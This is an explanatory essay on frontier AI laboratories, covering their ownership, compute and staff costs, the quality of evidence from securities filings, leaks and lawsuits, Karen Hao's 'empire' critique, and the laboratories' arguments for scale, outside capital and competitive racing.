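# Secrecy, money and social costs at frontier AI laboratories

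## What frontier AI laboratories are and how anyone knows about them

Frontier AI laboratories are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The word "laboratory" dates from the years when several of them were mainly research groups. They are now large businesses, and OpenAI has around a billion users. People argue about their secrecy, finances and effects on everyone else, and much of the argument depends on what outsiders can find out.

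### Which companies count, and who owns them

There is no official register of frontier AI laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers five developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

Two of these are independent companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. OpenAI is still private. It sent the US securities regulator a confidential draft registration in June 2026 but had not decided when it would sell shares (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). The other three belong to larger companies. Google owns DeepMind, Meta owns Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX owns the business he started as xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

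| Laboratory | Owner in December 2026 | Estimated compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent, privately held | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Independent, publicly traded | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

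The last column gives Epoch AI's estimates of each company's compute, the computing power it uses to train or run its models, measured in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The order may have changed since these estimates were made. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

Even the laboratories described as independent rely on other technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, its direct competitors. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

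Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold just over half the votes on most other matters. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, took the same corporate form in 2025.

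Whether any Chinese company counts as a frontier laboratory depends on how far behind the best models a company can be and still qualify. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, was the strongest model with freely downloadable weights on its cybersecurity measure. It performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

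California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the National Law Review explains. The compute threshold is already an unreliable marker of capability. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and many considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. A single model above the threshold brings a company under the Californian law, so the threshold may still identify the right companies while missing many of their best models.

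### Why a frontier model costs so much

Developers begin training a model by feeding a very large body of text to a program and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it predicts that text well. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, they teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Over the past decade, developers have found that models improve fairly reliably with more compute, data and money. The industry calls this scaling, and it is the main reason the laboratories' costs are so high.

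Most of the money goes on chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and a laboratory needs hundreds of thousands of them or more. Tully (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the total cost of a data centre. OpenAI reported that its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of roughly 1.5 million American homes.

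A company that rents its hardware pays for all of this through its suppliers' prices, so Anthropic could report a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 but only $482 million of capital spending. Tully notes that Anthropic has now started to buy the chips itself in some cases.

Running a finished model, called inference, is a separate expense. Every answer takes some compute, so the cost of inference rises with use, whereas a laboratory pays for training before the model has earned anything. Even a company with very many customers can spend less on inference than on research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that research and development took most of the $8.9 billion and that serving customers took less than a third, by the company's own estimate. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two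 in 2025.

The research share is large because training the model that customers use is only the last step. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, basic research and the production of artificial training data. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run now in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. This commonly quoted price leaves out most of what a model cost to develop. Laboratories also have a commercial motive for secrecy, because if most of the expense lies in finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the price.

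Staff are the second-largest expense, after compute, even though their salaries are some of the highest in the technology industry. Z.ai is a small laboratory, but its spending is well documented because it had to publish detailed accounts when it listed its shares in January 2026. It spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes $183 million to research compute, $72 million to staff and only $9 million to inference. This breakdown doesn't list data separately. Laboratories gather text from the web, license some of it, and pay people to write and rate examples, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much they spend on data in total.

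These costs recur. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*), so a laboratory that stopped training new models would probably soon lose customers. Some of the spending goes into internal models, which a laboratory uses itself but has not released. The public usually learns of these late or not at all. According to the bill tracker GovBuddy, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

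### The kinds of evidence

The sources for the figures above vary widely in quality. Securities filings are the strongest on money. An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. It contains annual accounts that an outside auditor has checked, and investors can sue over serious errors or omissions. The threat of such suits also leads companies to disclose unflattering facts that they would not otherwise publicize. For example, Nolan reported that Anthropic, in its S-1 of October 2026, estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies.

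Even so, an S-1 needs careful reading. The cover page carries a notice that the regulator does not vouch for the filing's accuracy. Figures for part of a year are normally unaudited. The risk section, which is 94 pages long in Anthropic's case, is partly legal self-protection, so it may list dangers the company does not expect. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who writes mostly about the dangers of AI, went through the document at length in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and judged such filings to be mostly repetitive boilerplate with some parts that matter a great deal. Anthropic left its third-quarter results blank, which some readers took for concealment, but Mowshowitz thought it more likely that 26 days was too little time to prepare them.

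A larger limit is that filings cover whole companies. Google and Meta publish company-wide accounts, and an outsider cannot tell from them how much computing goes to the frontier laboratory. OpenAI is still private and has not published an S-1.

Lawsuits reveal some of what the laboratories don't publish. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure, as Epoch AI noted. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, and old emails that a court makes public are often the best record of what executives intended at the time, because they didn't write them for the public. But each side's lawyers pick the documents that help their client, and judges let companies keep trade secrets sealed. Brockman's figure was also a plan, so actual spending may differ.

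Leaks arrive sooner than filings and can be quite accurate, at least on simple quantities, but the leaker chooses which pages to release. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion for that year. When the S-1 appeared ten months later, the audited figure was $4.6 billion, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The loss figures differed more. The December report gave a loss of $5.2 billion, based on an optimistic projection and excluding interest, tax and the falling value of equipment. The draft prospectus that leaked in September 2026 showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Both figures may be correct, because they count different costs, but a reader who saw only the first would have thought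 the company's finances much better than they were.

Account books do not record motives and decisions, so there is often no substitute for talking to insiders. If insiders give their names, other people can contradict them. Anonymous sources may speak more freely, but readers have to guess at their interests. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) relays remarks about the share sale that an unnamed early investor in Anthropic made to the BBC. That investor may be well informed, but presumably also stands to gain if the shares rise.

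Companies publish a lot about themselves in blog posts, policy papers and system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests and risks. Sometimes these publications are the only possible source. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer released a chart of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, in reply to a similar chart from OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "Labs rarely share this kind of data." Nobody outside the company had the data to draw the chart, so hardly anyone outside can check it. The company also chose what to release and when. Such statements deserve more trust when they are specific enough for later evidence to prove them wrong, or when they embarrass the company that makes them.

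Outside estimates are the only figures available when nobody has disclosed a number. Epoch AI estimated the compute figures in the table from companies' statements about electrical power, financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres. The ranges are wide. Google DeepMind may have had anywhere from one million to two and a half million H100-equivalents, and it may or may not have had more than OpenAI. Estimates also have the weaknesses of their sources. Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on The Information's reporting and called the result "somewhat speculative". Articles that repeat this estimate or the original leak add no independent evidence.

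### Four accounts of the same companies

People who have read the same filings and testimony describe these companies very differently. Some critics see extractive empires that take data, labour, land and water from people with little say in the matter and pass the gains to a few owners. The laboratories reply that useful and safe AI requires great scale, that scale requires outside capital, and that some of their secrecy protects the public. Other critics fear catastrophe more than exploitation and object to dangerous power without oversight. Mowshowitz, for instance, concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Many investors and analysts see these as ordinary companies in an unusually costly industry. Azhar wrote that Anthropic "is no longer a lab" but a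 business with satisfied customers and cash flow.

The four accounts disagree about whom the secrecy serves and whether investors' money has changed who controls the laboratories. They also disagree about who will bear the losses if revenue falls short of spending, and whether the companies influence governments more than the reverse. They differ widely on how large the costs are for people who live near the data centres, supply the training data or lose work to the models.

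## The case that the laboratories are extractive empires

The view that the laboratories resemble colonial empires owes most of its current popularity to *Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao. The book was a bestseller and won several awards, including the National Book Critics Circle Award. Hao uses the history of OpenAI to argue that the company and its rivals take what they need from people who are in no position to refuse, keep most of the gains, and present this as a service to humanity.

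### The argument step by step

Hao describes the European empires, in a passage in the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*, as powers that seized resources and exploited the people they subjugated. She says they justified this by claiming superiority and a need to compete with other empires. In an interview with Kuo (2025), *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, she lists five features that AI companies share with those empires.

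The companies claim resources that don't belong to them. They train models on data from billions of people who never agreed to that use. They also need land, electricity and water for data centres. In *Decolonizing the Future*, Hao told Hendrix (2025) that most American data centres go to rural communities with far less money and influence than the companies, and that the imbalance is worse in poorer countries.

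The laboratories also depend on cheap labour. Contract workers, many of them in poorer countries, rate chatbots' answers or read violent and sexual text to help train filters that block it. Hao could find only an ideological reason for paying a researcher a million-dollar package and a Kenyan moderator $2 an hour. She also argues that OpenAI exploits labour in order to replace it later, because the company is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

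The third feature is control over knowledge. Over the past decade, companies have hired many researchers who would once have worked at universities, and they publish less of what they find. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes*, for example, Hao writes that OpenAI never thoroughly checked whether the exams its GPT-4 model passed were already in the training data. A model that has seen the answers may be reciting them, and outsiders who cannot inspect the data cannot tell.

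The remaining two features are ways the companies justify themselves. Each presents itself as the responsible party that must stay ahead of worse rivals, often China, and each claims a mission to bring progress to everyone. Hao calls the belief in AGI quasi-religious. She applies the term both to people who expect utopia and to people who expect AI to destroy humanity, because both groups tend to conclude that people like themselves should control the technology. In a Mashable interview preserved in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), she said she first took such talk for marketing but changed her mind after hearing employees' voices quiver as they described the danger.

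Hao thinks these sources of power reinforce one another. A company that controls research can shape what the public believes about AI. Those beliefs attract money, chips and data, which help the company hire more of the field's researchers.

### Scale as a choice

Many critics of technology companies describe similar harms. Hao goes further and traces them to one decision, which was to build ever larger models.

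OpenAI's researchers popularised the so-called scaling laws, formulas that estimate how much models improve as they are scaled up. Hao sometimes just calls them "OpenAI's Laws", according to *The True Threat of OpenAI*, Deck's (2025) review for The Nation. Developers can use these formulas to predict what a larger model would gain, but they still choose whether to build it. As Hao put it in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, ChatGPT resulted from "thousands of subjective choices".

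By her account, rivalry drove those choices. DeepMind was pursuing AGI before OpenAI existed, but didn't treat it as a race that required enormous resources. OpenAI's founders disliked Google's dominance and chose to stay ahead by enlarging their models aggressively. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google's managers issued a "code red" and Meta turned from virtual worlds to AI. If this history is right, OpenAI had much more choice than the companies that followed it. A laboratory that refused to build larger models today would probably fall behind while the others carried on.

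Hao has two kinds of evidence that AI could have developed differently, and they support different conclusions. Some of her examples are small, specialised systems. Te Hiku Media, a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand, built a speech recognition tool to transcribe its archive. Hao told the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, that the broadcaster consulted its community throughout and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she praised AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and needed relatively few chips to train.

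These examples show that useful AI can be small, but not that a small model could do what ChatGPT does. Hao mostly argues that society should want different tools. AlphaFold is an awkward choice, though, because it came from DeepMind, which Hao counts among the empires.

Her claim about DeepSeek is stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Hao told Mashable this proved that the industry's huge spending was unnecessary. Some people suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one. Hao replied that OpenAI could have distilled its own models. But she concedes a good deal with that reply, since somebody has to build the expensive model before anybody can distil it. She also made the argument only after finishing the book, and The Irish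 Times regretted that *Empire of AI* went to print before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Her reporting can't settle the technical question of whether developers could have reached the same abilities with much less compute.

### How Hao reported the book

Hao spent three days at OpenAI's offices in 2019 for a profile in MIT Technology Review. Near the start, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, paused for about twelve seconds, she told Cadwalladr (2026) in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*. The profile was critical, and OpenAI refused to speak to her for three years.

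When Hao began the book, OpenAI agreed to cooperate. After almost six months of talks it changed its mind, and its press team withdrew an invitation to interview employees at the headquarters. She suspects that the company disliked her contacting its staff directly.

She did more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. Around 90 were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and about 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, which supplies training data. She also obtained internal memos and Slack messages. She reported from half a dozen countries, meeting content moderators in Kenya, a refugee in Colombia who labelled data for pennies, and campaigners against data centres in Chile and Uruguay.

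OpenAI has said very little about Hao's book. Shortly before publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had participated in only two of the forthcoming books about it. He added that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things". Hao told Big Think later that year that OpenAI had not otherwise responded. The company did comment on her earlier Wall Street Journal story about the Kenyan moderators. Hao recalls that it called their work necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity.

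This silence makes the book harder to judge. OpenAI hasn't publicly shown where Hao is wrong, but readers also lack its account of many disputed events. Hao said the company's refusal made it harder to reflect its perspective accurately.

### Stronger and weaker parts of the evidence

Hao's evidence is strongest on OpenAI's internal history, for which she has many witnesses and the company's own documents. The growth of secrecy is also easy to confirm. Hao told Brodsky, in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, that outsiders can no longer see OpenAI's datasets, and the laboratories hardly deny the general point, as Kaplan's remark that data is rarely shared showed.

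Hao's evidence on labour comes mainly from long interviews with workers. Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan contractor, had to review 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month, and told her that the work ruined his mental health and contributed to the end of his marriage. The interviews are good evidence of what happened to Okinyi and some of his colleagues, but there are too few to show how typical their experience was, and that contract dates from 2021.

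The evidence on land and water is more mixed. Daniel Pena, a scholar in Montevideo, sued Uruguay's environment ministry to obtain the water terms of a proposed Google data centre and won in 2023. Such documents are strong evidence of what a company planned, though actual use may differ. For a Google project in Chile, Hao's *Empire of AI* relied on a water figure that she admitted in November 2025 was wrong. The South American projects are weak evidence of what a frontier model needs, because they belonged to Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run search, email and office software as well as AI.

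Hao's economic explanation is weaker still. She told The Intercept (2026) that empires amass wealth by using extraordinary amounts of labour and paying too little or nothing for it. This fits the laboratories' accounts badly, at least for contract workers. Anthropic ran at a heavy loss in 2025, and its largest cost is compute, not labour. If data workers receive only a small share of the spending, the laboratories could pay them much more with little effect on their finances. That would make the low wages harder to excuse, but also a poor explanation of how the companies grew. Their free use of other people's writing is a more plausible explanation, because no large language model could exist without it.

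### Other books that make a similar case

Deck points out that Hao's comparison builds on academic work about "data colonialism", a term that dates from 2019, and that she had already written a series called "AI Colonialism" for MIT Technology Review.

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), published before ChatGPT, treats AI as literally an extractive industry. Crawford visits a lithium mine in Nevada, then turns to warehouse labour, training data and how states use AI. Her argument doesn't centre on any single company, so it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI is typical. In *Feeding the Machine* (2024), James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant call AI an "extraction machine" and follow seven people connected to it, from a data annotator in Uganda to an investor in Silicon Valley. Muldoon, Graham and Cant have studied working conditions for years and look mainly to organised workers for a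 remedy.

The AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* (2025) is more about monopoly than colonialism. The report focuses on a few large companies' control of computing, data and capital, and argues that governments and the public should curb it. This diagnosis could be right even if OpenAI does not resemble the British Empire.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna dismiss most claims about AI's abilities as hype. Models have improved so much since then that this is now the weakest part of the critics' case. The argument about extraction doesn't depend on it, since a very capable technology can still be built on unfair treatment of the people who supplied its raw material.

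These authors share sources and read one another, and AI Now interviewed Hao for its own series, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It is stronger evidence where they did separate fieldwork, as with the annotators in Uganda and the moderators in Kenya.

### Company histories with better access

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* came out on the same day as Hao's book. Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, interviewed Altman and some of his family and friends. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called her book the authorised version, although "no hagiography".

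The two books largely agree on the facts. Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's account and often added to it. Both report that senior executives had complained of dishonesty and manipulation before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Hagey and Hao probably shared some sources, but their agreement is still reassuring because only one of them had the company's cooperation.

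Hagey and Hao disagree about what the facts mean. Hagey attributes some of Altman's behaviour to a dislike of conflict and the habits of Silicon Valley, while Hao thinks the company betrayed its mission. Transformer preferred Hagey's *The Optimist* overall, but thought she was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word. Her access helped her draw a fuller portrait, but it may also have made her less sceptical.

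Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows both Altman and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind. In Olson's telling, both began with idealistic aims and came to depend on a technology giant, Altman on Microsoft and Hassabis on Google. Olson shares Hao's worry about concentrated power and has praised Hao's book, but her explanation is simpler: the idealists needed rich patrons because computing was so expensive. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on long interviews with Hassabis and gives a more sympathetic picture of DeepMind. None of these histories covers data workers or people who live near data centres in much depth, so they can't confirm or refute the most distinctive part of Hao's argument.

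Mallaby's subject also raises the question of whether OpenAI can stand for the whole industry. Hao originally planned to write about the industry and chose OpenAI because readers needed a story to follow. This was reasonable because OpenAI set the pace that others tried to match. But she spoke to more than twice as many people from OpenAI as from the five other companies combined, and she writes at length about Altman's character. In 2026 she told Cadwalladr that replacing a bad leader with a good one would not solve the problem, which is that a few people can make decisions for billions who cannot hold them to account. The chapters on Altman do little to support this claim. To establish it, she would need to show that laboratories with quite different leaders treat outsiders in much the same way.

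### Whether the comparison explains anything

Reviewers mostly admired the reporting but disagreed about the word "empire". The Center for Digital Action read it as both a description and a moral judgement. The Economist thought Hao went too far. Transformer found it distasteful that she compared the AI boom to the cotton gin, which intensified American slavery, and thought such comparisons risked trivialising terrible crimes. Hao concedes part of this. She said in a talk, reported in the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*, that AI companies do not engage in the "overt violence and brutality" of colonial history.

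The concession matters more than it may seem, because force made colonial extraction possible. Chileans faced no threat of violence when they campaigned for years against Google's project, and they got the company to send people to meet them. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots by choice. Hao's best answer concerns poorer countries that offer their people, minerals and data in the hope of a place in the industry. She told AI Now that they have little else to offer because colonialism left them poor. This is a serious explanation of why they accept bad terms, but it applies equally to clothing factories and copper mines.

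The comparison may also fit too many companies. Deck, who is sympathetic, notes that Google, Meta, Amazon and Netflix expanded worldwide in pursuit of scale long before ChatGPT. If every global technology company is an empire, calling AI laboratories empires doesn't explain what is special about them.

Some critics reject the way Hao judges the industry. Position Papers' *Asking important questions about AI* objected that no industry has zero impact and that a book about wind turbines could contain similar scenes. Transformer pointed to technology's long record of improving life expectancy, child mortality and living standards, which Hao omits from her pessimistic account of past technological revolutions. Hao told Mashable that the same people always lose and the same people always gain. Long-run averages don't show who is harmed in the meantime, which is her concern, but she doesn't try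 to weigh the harms against the benefits either, and without that it is hard to say whether the industry is worse than others. Her proposals are also thin. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* supported her thesis but called her roadmap for change "a little rudimentary".

The comparison is most useful where it leads to testable predictions. Hao likens the laboratories to the British East India Company, which began as a trading business, gained political power in India with the Crown's support, and eventually lost its territory to the state. She expects the US government to back the AI companies' expansion in a similar way and perhaps one day to take over their assets.

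She also argues that empires depend on the resources they take and weaken when people withhold them. In May 2026 she told Cadwalladr that protests had stalled more than $100 billion worth of American data centre projects in 2025, and that "the empire is beginning to crumble". She cited OpenAI's closure of its video generator, Sora, as one sign of this. She attributed the closure to a shortage of computing power, nervous investors and flat usage, and credited grassroots action for all three. But people who lose interest in a product are not necessarily resisting anything, and if every commercial failure counts as resistance, no evidence could contradict her. Six months later Anthropic went public at a valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion. Local protest can delay individual data centres, but there is little sign so far that it has weakened the leading companies.

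## The laboratories' own case for scale, outside capital and selective secrecy

The laboratories worked out much of their case for size and secrecy before they had anything to sell. It rests on four premises: capable AI costs more than donors will give, safety researchers need access to the strongest models, less careful companies will lead if careful ones hold back, and publishing some methods helps rivals and people who want to misuse AI. A reader who accepts all four can defend much of what Hao condemns, though probably not the wages.

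### Why OpenAI took investors' money

OpenAI's founders first argued nearly the opposite, that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate better on benefiting people. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, introduced a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers pledged $1 billion.

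By March 2019, after a dispute among the founders over control and funding, the company had changed its mind and announced a for-profit arm. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The nonprofit's board would stay in charge. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that.

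OpenAI was right that donations could not pay for frontier AI. It later said that its nonprofit had raised only about $130 million of the promised $1 billion, and Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was nearly seventy times what the nonprofit had raised. Governments, however, have funded projects of this size, such as the Apollo programme, though none seems to have offered to fund OpenAI.

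The founders were worse at predicting what the investment would lead to. In 2019 OpenAI planned to work only on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to find a way to earn a return after building safe AGI. It began selling access to its models in 2020 and dropped the cap on returns in 2025.

### How much of the progress came from scale

The case for capital also depends on the assumption that AI improves mainly because companies use more compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that models began improving faster at around the same time. From April 2024, the best score on its index of many tests rose almost twice as fast as before. But this was also roughly when developers began using reinforcement learning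 to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The timing alone therefore can't show how much of the acceleration came from more compute and how much from the new training method.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year, but found that growth in compute had contributed even more to models' improvement. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated a gain of about 4.5-fold a year for practical tasks such as programming.

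Kaplan, of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This fits Anthropic's disclosure that most of its models had stayed below 10^26 operations. But he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from OpenAI's models, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. OpenAI had evidently made its models much more capable without improving the first stage.

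These figures don't prove that the improvement was cheap, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. The first stage also continued to matter. The blogger Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's first-stage results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2.

Compute is also hard to separate from algorithms because some algorithms bring large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, might save a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A company that never trained large models would hardly notice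 the benefit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a real example, the transformer, which is the design behind today's chatbots. It replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows as developers scale up.

According to the same article, until 2022 developers followed a scaling rule, named after Kaplan, that led them to build models too large for the amount of training text, so some of the early scale was wasted.

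A rough calculation helps reconcile Kaplan's two statements. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to Anthropic at the end of 2025 could complete 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. The final training run of a Claude model therefore uses very little of the company's computing capacity, and most of the rest goes to searching for better methods.

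Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for that search, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and labour includes work done by AI. Doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%, while doubling labour as well doubles it. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli calculated that this share falls below half after allowing for the extra chips that Anthropic had reason to buy as AI made its researchers more productive.

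The companies probably needed great scale to discover their methods, even though an individual model may need much less. This supports the case for capital more than the claim that each better model requires a much bigger training run. It doesn't answer Hao's question of whether society should have wanted these models.

### Whether safety researchers need their own laboratory

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. It concluded that researchers need an organisation that can afford such models and also puts safety first. OpenAI had similarly argued in its 2018 Charter that advocacy would not be enough unless it also worked at the cutting edge.

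Events in 2026 support the claim about dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Nobody could have found this evidence by testing a much weaker model.

But a researcher can study a model without belonging to the company that built it. METR, which doesn't train frontier models, spent part of October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Independent researchers can also download models that are only six or seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Somebody still has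 to build the most capable model before anyone can test it. That gives companies a reason to admit outsiders, but it is a rather weak reason for every safety-minded group to found its own company.

The premise also doesn't require a company to be first. Anthropic trained its first Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critique of that model's 2024 release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given an early investor the impression that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The critique concedes that this was never a firm public commitment. Anthropic now releases some of the strongest models in the world, and it needs the third premise to justify doing so.

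### Why careful companies race

OpenAI has worried about a race since at least 2018, when it promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. A year later it repeated that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. It has not publicly acted on the promise, although several rivals now say they share its concern for safety.

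Anthropic argues that abstaining from building AI would leave the technology to others. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic instead tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top.

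This reasoning can be sound for one company and still lead to disaster when several adopt it. Suppose two companies care nothing about money and want only to maximise the chance that advanced AI turns out well. Each believes it is the more careful of the two. The invented numbers below are one company's estimates of that chance, in percent. Its rival's estimates are the same with the roles reversed.

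| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 90 | 40 |
| **Company races** | 80 | 60 |

If both companies hold back, there is plenty of time for safety work and the chance is 90%. If only the rival races, a careless company leads and the chance drops to 40%. If both race, it is 60%, so a company that expects its rival to race will race too. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected chance is 40 + 50p percent for holding back and 60 + 20p percent for racing. These are equal when p is two-thirds, so a company holds back only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Two suspicious companies therefore end up at 60%, although both would have preferred 90%, and each takes the other's racing as confirmation of its suspicion.

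The problem comes from each company's belief that its rival is less careful. If a company thought its rival was equally careful, the 40 would become 80, and it would do better to hold back regardless of what the rival did. Both companies act as if they were the more careful one, so at least one of them must be mistaken.

Money makes this worse. Suppose that a company which races alone also wins customers, and values them as much as 15 percentage points. Its payoff from racing alone rises from 80 to 95, which makes racing the better choice even if it fully trusts its rival not to race. In the first version of the example, the companies could escape the race if each could verify what the other was doing, but now they would also need some penalty for racing.

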